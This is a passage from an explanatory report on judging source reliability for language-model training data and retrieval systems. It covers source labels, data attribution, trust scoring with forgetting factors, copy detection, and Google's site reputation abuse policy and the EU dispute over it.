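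| Domain and period | 1,000 | 20% |
| Domain, topic and period | 400 | 45% |

A label with only the domain would give the model little basis for distinguishing the new health articles from the old ones. The periods could be calendar years, so the developer wouldn't have to decide when the site declined or include a judgment of its quality in the label.

This proposal is inferred from the experiments, and nobody seems to have tested it. Studies that *Beyond URLs* cites have used dates to adjust a model to a particular year, or to choose between models trained on data from different years. They addressed outdated knowledge, not sources that had become less reliable. Adding coarse topics to web addresses also cancelled the addresses' benefit, which is some evidence against the proposal.

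Narrow labels have other drawbacks. A small site may publish only a few articles on a topic each year, too few for the model to learn from. Keeping the domain as a separate part of the label would at least let the model fall back on the site's wider record. The newest period is the hardest to judge, because other writers may not have corrected errors from that period yet. In the experiment with aliases, an unfamiliar tag sometimes did better than the reliable one, so a label for a new year might make a model trust the source more than it should.

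A small experiment could test the idea. Researchers could invent a source that is accurate until a certain year and unreliable afterwards, and include later documents that expose its errors. They could train one model with domain labels and another with dated domain labels, then add new false claims from the source to the training data and see which model learns fewer of them.

### What has to wait for retraining

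New weights and labels take effect only at the next training run, but a developer can correct particular claims sooner. Slocum and colleagues found that prompt instructions changed the model's answers only until someone challenged those answers, and that directly editing the stored fact worked poorly. Fine-tuning on thousands of varied documents produced much more durable changes. Writing 40,000 documents cost about $80 per fact. The researchers used this method to teach falsehoods, but it should also work for correcting them.

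Developers can only correct errors they know about, and a source that has been unreliable for two years may have published thousands. Fine-tuning a model on corrections to the known errors wouldn't necessarily change how it treats the source's next article. Making a model forget is no easier, since Matlin and colleagues cite research in which suppressed behaviour came back and related knowledge was damaged. *Brand-as-Memory* suggests that finding where a model stores its associations with news brands could help to reduce them.

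If a model was trained with labels, the developer can also put a trusted label before the user's question. If the labels included time periods, the developer could choose a label from before the source declined. That could improve answers about settled science, but it might make answers about recent events worse.

### Finding out whether a source mattered

Data attribution means estimating how particular training documents affected a model. A developer could use it to judge whether downgrading a source is worth the trouble, since the source's false claims may also appear on hundreds of other sites.

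The most direct method is to train the model again without the source. If f is the model's score on some test, the source's effect is

effect of removal = f(model trained without the source) − f(model trained with it)

Training a large model twice is too expensive, but a developer could train small models with and without the source, repeating each run to allow for chance. The test should include claims the source got wrong and true facts that only it reported. If removing the source hardly changes the answers about the false claims, the models probably learned those answers elsewhere. A small model may remember less than a large one, though, so finding no effect is not conclusive. Matlin and colleagues also point out that removing a source and changing its weight are different interventions, so a result for one doesn't settle the other.

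Cheaper methods use copies of a model that its developer saved during training. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measure how far each step of training moved the model towards its final state. If θₜ stands for all the model's parameters before step t, and θ* for their final values, the contribution of the text used in that step is

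contribution = ‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖²

The researchers then estimate how much each document contributed to the step. In the models they studied, literature contributed more early in training, and science and technology contributed more later. On a small model, estimates from their shortcut correlated with the exact calculation at 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late.

A developer could add up a source's contributions by year, but a high total wouldn't show whether the model had learned truths or falsehoods from it. Nishida and colleagues cite research indicating that the documents with the most influence on an answer may not state the fact in question. Deleting every page that repeats a false claim might therefore leave other documents that lead the model to repeat it.

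Deleting whole documents can be a blunt way to make a model less toxic. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues ranked documents by their influence on a small model's toxicity. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalising particular words and their neighbours during training, without deleting any documents, reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. If false claims behave similarly, a developer may do better to target the passages that contain them than to drop the whole source. But a false claim can be harder to locate than an insult, because each of its words may be harmless on its own.

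### When publishers block crawlers

The mix of sources in a corpus can also change without anyone rating them. Publishers can use robots.txt, a file of instructions on their websites, to ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that StepFun's crawler, which processes about a billion pages a day, follows these instructions. If a careful newspaper blocks such a crawler, its new articles stay out of the corpus, as if the developer had given them a weight of zero.

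Suppose a corpus has 10 billion tokens of news, 6 billion from careful newspapers and 4 billion from careless sites. If publishers block half of the careful text, 3 billion careful tokens remain out of 7 billion. The careless sites' share rises from 40% to 57%, even though their weights and output are unchanged. Blocking could easily shift the mix in this direction, because a publisher that sells its reporting has more reason to block crawlers than a site that wants to spread a message.

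When a newspaper blocks crawlers, its reputation in later models also stays as it was before the block. The corpus may still contain articles collected earlier, so a model trained next year would learn about the newspaper only from its older work. If the newspaper has since declined, the model has no recent articles to learn that from, and a label with only the domain name would preserve the old reputation.

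A developer can limit the damage by recording why each source is missing and comparing the mix of sources after every crawl. If careful newspapers make up less of the mix than before, the developer can license their articles or lower the weight of careless sites. Repeating the remaining careful articles more often would restore the proportions, but it wouldn't replace the missing reporting.

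## Retrieval: updating a source's score as evidence arrives

A search tool can act on a downgrade within hours because it keeps each source's score outside the model. The operator changes one number, and the next ranking uses it. Suppose the tool ranks pages by multiplying each page's relevance to the question by its source's score. An article with a relevance of 0.9 from a newspaper scoring 0.94 gets 0.85, and a page with a relevance of 0.7 from a source scoring 0.9 gets 0.63. If the operator cuts the newspaper's score to 0.56, its article gets 0.50 and drops below the other page.

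It usually takes much longer to find out that a source has changed. Wikipedia's editors and NewsGuard's journalists can review only a limited number of publishers, so researchers have looked for ways to calculate scores from sources' claims.

### Scoring sites by their facts

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) scored websites by whether their facts were correct instead of by how many other sites linked to them. It defined a site's accuracy as the probability that a value the site gives for a fact is correct. Having few facts therefore doesn't lower a small site's score, as long as those facts are correct.

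Sixteen programs read web pages and extracted simple three-part statements, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The researchers then had to work out which statements were true and which sites were accurate, although each answer depends on the other. They began by assuming that every site was right 80% of the time, and repeated two steps until the numbers settled:

1. Estimate how likely each value is to be true, given which sites state it and how accurate those sites are.
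2. Set each site's accuracy to the average probability of the statements it makes.

In step 1, a site with accuracy A gives the true value with probability A, and each of n possible false values with probability (1 − A)/n. Compared with a value that no site states, each site that states a value therefore multiplies its odds by

nA / (1 − A)

If n is 10, a site with an accuracy of 0.9 multiplies the odds of the value it gives by 90, and a site with an accuracy of 0.5 multiplies them by 10. Suppose the better site gives someone's birth year as 1950 and two of the weaker sites give 1951. Together the weaker sites multiply the odds of 1951 by 100, so 1951 narrowly wins. That is reasonable if each got the date independently. If one copied the other, their combined factor should be only 10, and 1950 should win easily.

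The extraction programs made far more mistakes than the websites did. In one of the paper's examples, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five programs of varying quality read the pages and extracted each nationality 12 times, an apparent tie. The paper's main advance was to estimate the accuracy of the programs as well as the sites, so that claims extracted only by poor programs counted for little. A developer who uses a language model to extract claims needs a similar safeguard, or newspapers will lose points for the model's misreadings.

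The team applied the method to 2.8 billion statements from more than 2 billion pages, which gave them enough material to score 119 million pages and 5.6 million of the 26 million sites. When the researchers examined 100 sites with scores above 0.9, they judged 85 to be trustworthy. Most of the other 15 stated only trivial facts, as when a site about Hindi films repeatedly says that a film is in Hindi. None of the 15 failed because its facts were wrong.

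The scores were almost unrelated to PageRank. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy.

The method is better at finding accurate but obscure sites than at detecting that a famous one has declined. A newspaper that invents quotations can still print correct birth dates, and a declining source could raise its score by adding easy facts like these. The CDC's rewritten page on autism would also be hard to catch, because "studies have not ruled out" a link doesn't fit a three-part statement with one correct value.

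Sites that agree with one another can all be wrong, and so can the newspapers that Wikipedia's editors trust. The researchers reduced this risk by setting the starting scores from Freebase, a public database of facts, instead of starting every site at 80%. This roughly halved the error in their estimates of which statements were true. But Freebase also supplied many of the answers they used to measure that error, so the improvement probably looks larger than it was.

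### Giving reliable sources more votes

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to language models that answer from retrieved documents. Some earlier systems took the majority answer from the documents, which works only if most of them are trustworthy. Another labelled documents as more or less credible based on their source's reputation, but the researchers object that reputation "does not necessarily reflect actual reliability".

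Their system first writes test questions from the documents. A page claiming that 5G networks cause COVID-19 would produce the question "What causes COVID-19?" The system puts each question to every source separately, so the model answers from that source's documents alone or responds that it doesn't know. After discarding answers that the documents don't support and grouping those that mean the same thing, it estimates each source's reliability:

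1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer whose supporters have the largest total weight.
3. Set each source's reliability, w, to the share of its answers that were chosen, ignoring the questions it couldn't answer.
4. Set its new weight to Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources, and return to step 2 until the weights settle.

When a user asks a question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant information, then takes a weighted vote among them.

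One test question was when the eighth season of the television series Shameless would return. Of six sources, two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017 and three gave no date. The two that agreed had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, which gave them a combined weight of about 1.5. The source that gave 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.3, so the system chose 2017, which was correct.

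In a harsher test, each of nine sources was right either 90% or 10% of the time. A simple majority vote became much less accurate once more than four of the nine were bad, while the weighted vote lost little accuracy. In another test with 1,000 sources, consulting only four gave 76.8% accuracy, versus 78.0% for all 1,000, and used less than 1% as much text. Choosing the four most reliable sources without checking that they covered the subject gave only 68.9%.

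The researchers also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a breaking-news account on X. They used Google News to check each claim and compared the results with fact-checkers' verdicts.

| Source | Estimated share of true claims | Share according to fact-checkers | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.18 | 0.17 | 95% |
| Politician B | 0.54 | 0.61 | 93% |
| Account on X | 0.66 | 0.74 | 80% |

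Fact-checkers pick claims that look doubtful, so the low figures don't mean that politician A is usually wrong. The system did worst on the X account because few other sources had covered such recent events. This lack of coverage limits how quickly any such method can react, because a new false story has the least evidence against it in its first few hours.

Hwang and colleagues calculate the scores before the system goes into use, so someone has to update them periodically. They warn that a reliable source could suddenly publish a lot of false information, for example after its account is hacked, and suggest developing a version that updates the scores continuously.

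### When sources copy one another

Cross-checking assumes that sources make mistakes independently. Suppose five sources answer the same questions. A and B work independently and are each right 90% of the time. C is right 60% of the time, and D and E copy C. To keep the example simple, assume that sources give the same wrong answer only through copying.

C, D and E have three of the five votes, so their answer wins every time. The system scores them as always right, and scores A and B as right only when they agree with C, which happens 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6). Repeating the steps makes this worse, because C, D and E now get a weight of 4 each, while A and B get 1.7 each.

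| Source | True accuracy | Estimate with five separate sources | Estimate with C, D and E as one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| D and E | 0.60 | 1.00 | Included in C |

This can happen without any plot, since hundreds of news sites may reprint one agency's story. An operator can group identical articles and count each group once, but this misses reworded copies. Shared mistakes are a better clue. If two sites misspell the same name in the same way, they have probably copied, whereas both may have looked up the same correct date. Dong and colleagues left copy detection across billions of sources as an open problem, but it should be easier for an operator who scores a few thousand publishers.

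Exclusive stories cause a different problem. If only one source answers a question, its answer wins the vote unopposed, and the formula counts this in the source's favour. A newspaper that invents exclusive interviews could improve its score with each one it publishes. The operator should leave claims from a single source out of the score until someone has confirmed or refuted them.

### A score that forgets

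Once somebody has checked a source's claims, the operator needs a rule for combining the results. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed one for online traders, such as sellers on eBay. Applied to a publisher with r supported claims and s unsupported ones, it is

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The extra numbers have the same effect as starting every source with one supported and one unsupported claim. An unchecked source therefore scores 0.5, and one with seven supported claims and one unsupported claim scores 0.8. The starting values matter less as more evidence arrives.

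This formula treats a claim from ten years ago like one from this morning. As ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out, the basic model assumes that behaviour never changes. Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor λ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the old counts at each new check:

new r = λ × old r + 1 if the claim is supported, or + 0 if it is not
new s = λ × old s + 0 if the claim is supported, or + 1 if it is not

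If λ is 1, every check counts equally, and if it is 0, only the latest check counts. For values in between, the sum of r and s cannot exceed 1/(1 − λ). When λ is 0.95, that limit is 20, and the score depends mostly on the last few dozen checks.

Suppose checkers have examined 1,000 of a newspaper's claims and found 980 supported and 20 unsupported. Without forgetting, its score is 981/1,002, or 0.98. The newspaper then dismisses its fact-checkers, and half of the next 40 claims are wrong. The counts become 1,000 supported and 40 unsupported, and the score falls only to 0.96.

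With λ = 0.95, a source that is right 98% of the time settles at r = 19.6 and s = 0.4, for a score of 0.94. After the same 40 claims, the old counts have shrunk to 13% (0.95⁴⁰), and the score is about 0.56. The score drops below 0.75 after about 11 of these claims, compared with more than 900 without forgetting.

But the same sensitivity makes the score easier to attack. Suppose the newspaper hasn't declined, but its opponents submit ten false complaints and the operator accepts them all. With λ = 0.95, the score falls to about 0.58, almost as low as after the real decline. Without forgetting, it falls only to 0.97.

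| Forgetting factor λ | Largest possible total of r and s | Score before | After 40 claims, half of them wrong | After ten false complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | No limit | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

No value of λ in the table makes the score respond strongly to the real decline and weakly to the false complaints. A value of 0.99 is a reasonable compromise for most publishers, but an operator who wants both speed and safety has to control which evidence enters the score.

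The forgetting factor also limits how high a score can go. A source that never makes a mistake reaches only 0.95 if λ is 0.95, and 0.92 if λ is 0.90. An operator who changes λ therefore has to change any cut-off too.

Forgetting also depends on the number of checks, not on elapsed time. If λ is 0.95, a newspaper that gets 20 checks a day loses almost two thirds of its old record in a day, while a journal that gets two a month takes ten months to lose as much. The operator could apply λ once a week instead, so that a burst of complaints doesn't erase years of good work.

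### Making a fast score harder to manipulate

Verifying complaints before counting them removes most of the false ones. If checkers reject nine of the ten in the example, the score falls only from 0.94 to 0.89. But true complaints can also mislead. A newspaper that publishes 500 claims a week with a 2% error rate makes ten errors a week. If its critics report those ten and the operator enters them as failed checks, the score drops to 0.58 even though the newspaper's accuracy hasn't changed.

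The operator should therefore calculate the score only from claims picked at random, and use complaints to decide which sources need a larger sample. If 2% of a newspaper's claims are false, a random sample of 40 will contain five or more false ones about once in 1,000 tries. If half are false, the sample will almost certainly contain at least five. A sample of 40 is much worse at detecting a smaller decline. If the share of false claims rose from 2% to 10%, about 63% of such samples would still contain fewer than five false claims.

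Random samples can also miss a rare but serious falsehood, or one confined to a few subjects, as at the CDC. The operator can take separate samples for sensitive topics and give serious errors more weight, so that an invented quotation could count for more than a wrong street number. Jøsang and Ismail similarly let each piece of feedback carry its own weight, so that a trader can't build a reputation on trivial sales.

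They also propose giving less weight to feedback from people with poor reputations. Under their formula, a complaint from someone with three upheld complaints and none rejected counts as half a complaint. With three upheld and three rejected, it counts as 0.29, and a newcomer's complaint counts as zero. Ten new accounts could then do no damage, but a first complaint from someone the newspaper had misquoted would also count for nothing. It is fairer to use the complainant's record only to decide which complaints to check first.

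A good record doesn't guarantee honesty. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built good ratings by praising one another and making honest sales.

Limiting how far a score can move each day gives the operator time to discover an attack. If the score can fall by at most 0.05 a day, the ten false complaints take eight days to lower it from 0.94 to 0.58. But the limit also slows the fall in a hacked news site's score while the site is publishing falsehoods, so the operator needs a way around it. A short hold on the site's new pages would work, provided it requires direct evidence of a break-in and expires unless someone renews it.

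Requiring a second signal before downgrading a source protects sound sources and misses only a few more degraded ones. In the earlier example of a developer who rates 1,000 sources, the less strict test made 18 correct downgrades and 49 mistaken ones. If the developer also required a positive result from a second, equally good test, correct downgrades would fall to about 16 and mistaken ones to two or three. The second signal could come from a politically mixed panel or from a rater in another country. The calculation holds only if the two signals' errors are independent, so a panel that has just read news reports about the first test adds little.

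A downgraded source also needs a way to regain its score. With λ = 0.95, 40 supported claims in a row would raise the newspaper's score from 0.56 to 0.90. But if the tool no longer shows its articles, readers won't report on them, and without new checks the score will stay where it is. The operator should therefore keep sampling downgraded sources. Sources that decline repeatedly should have to pass more checks each time, or they could behave well just long enough to raise their scores again.

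Jøsang and Ismail's formula needs only the two running totals, which saves storage but makes mistakes hard to undo. If the operator learns in June that ten complaints from March were false, they can't tell from the totals how much to add back. An operator who keeps a dated log of every check, with the reason for each result, can delete the false complaints and recalculate the score.

### Google and rented reputations

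Google has faced a similar conflict between speed and fairness over sites that rent out their reputations. For example, a newspaper may let an outside company run a discount-code section on its website. The section then ranks higher than it would on the company's own site, because Google's systems give it some of the credit the newspaper earned with its journalism.

Google announced a policy against this in March 2024 and began enforcing it in May. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google was still enforcing it entirely by hand that November, when it tightened the rule. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) says that hosting outside content to exploit the host's ranking is a violation even if the host supervises the content. Freelance articles and properly marked affiliate links (links that earn a commission) are not violations in themselves.

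A page of correct discount codes can break this rule, because the rule concerns who earned the reputation, not whether the page is accurate. AI developers have a similar concern, since a trusted name can end up on work by people who never earned the trust. The methods above may not prevent this. For example, when a page has too few facts to score, Dong and colleagues' method can merge it with others on the same site, so a small rented section could get its host's score.

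In January 2025 Google's staff began to act against German sites. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) describes a search for discount codes for Zalando, an online clothing shop. Outside content on news sites had held many of the top results but had now disappeared from them.

Four press publishers' associations asked the European Commission to intervene. In a joint letter published by the European Magazine Media Association, they complained that Google's manual penalties were opaque and inconsistent and ignored editorial oversight and content quality. They reported sharp drops in rankings in France, Germany, Poland, Spain, Italy and elsewhere, and feared that freelance journalism would become invisible.

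Google's written rule is narrower than the fear about freelancers suggests, but it depends on whether a publisher is attempting to exploit its ranking, and outsiders can't easily check how a reviewer judges that. The objection about oversight is stronger, because an editor who checks a rented section may well make it more accurate. Google says it doesn't take a site's account of how it produced the content at face value, which is sensible, since any publisher can claim to supervise its partners. Checking a random sample of the section's pages would show whether the supervision works.

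On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits how the largest technology platforms treat other businesses. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) reports that the Commission was concerned that the policy affected a "common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites". Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* called the investigation misguided and noted that a German court had dismissed a similar claim. Google risked a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

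Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced a compromise on 28 August, two days before it took effect. Outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), a manual penalty still lowers the offending section's ranking. The penalty has no effect for users inside the area, but Google may separate the section from the rest of the site so that it gradually ranks on its own merits. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, calls this "a withdrawal of a subsidy" rather than a penalty.

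Suppose a newspaper has a beta score of 0.94 and its new discount section has no record. If the section inherits that score, it also gets 0.94. If it is scored separately, it starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.86 once 18 of 20 checked claims are supported. A penalty could push it below 0.5 even if every claim in it were correct. Separation is the better rule for a developer who cares about accuracy, because the section gets the score that its own pages justify.

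Separation is slower than a manual penalty, though. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026) notes that a penalty could remove a section from search almost overnight, whereas Google gives no timetable for separation. European publishers have gained some protection from mistaken penalties, but European users may see rented pages near the top of search results for longer. The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed the change and said the Commission would monitor whether the new policy complied with the law.

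The dispute also affects AI answers. In May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written responses in its search engine (PPC Land, 2026). Since one page can now have two rankings, people in Boston and Berlin who ask the same question could get answers from different sources.

Google's procedure includes some of the safeguards a developer would need. Google notifies the site's owner of a penalty, limits it to the offending section and accepts requests for reconsideration. A publisher can't escape the penalty by moving the pages to another folder on the same site, which Google may treat as evasion. It can usually move them to a new domain, though, because a new domain has no reputation to exploit. The August update added mediation for eligible sites whose owners still disagree after reconsideration, but it doesn't define eligibility.
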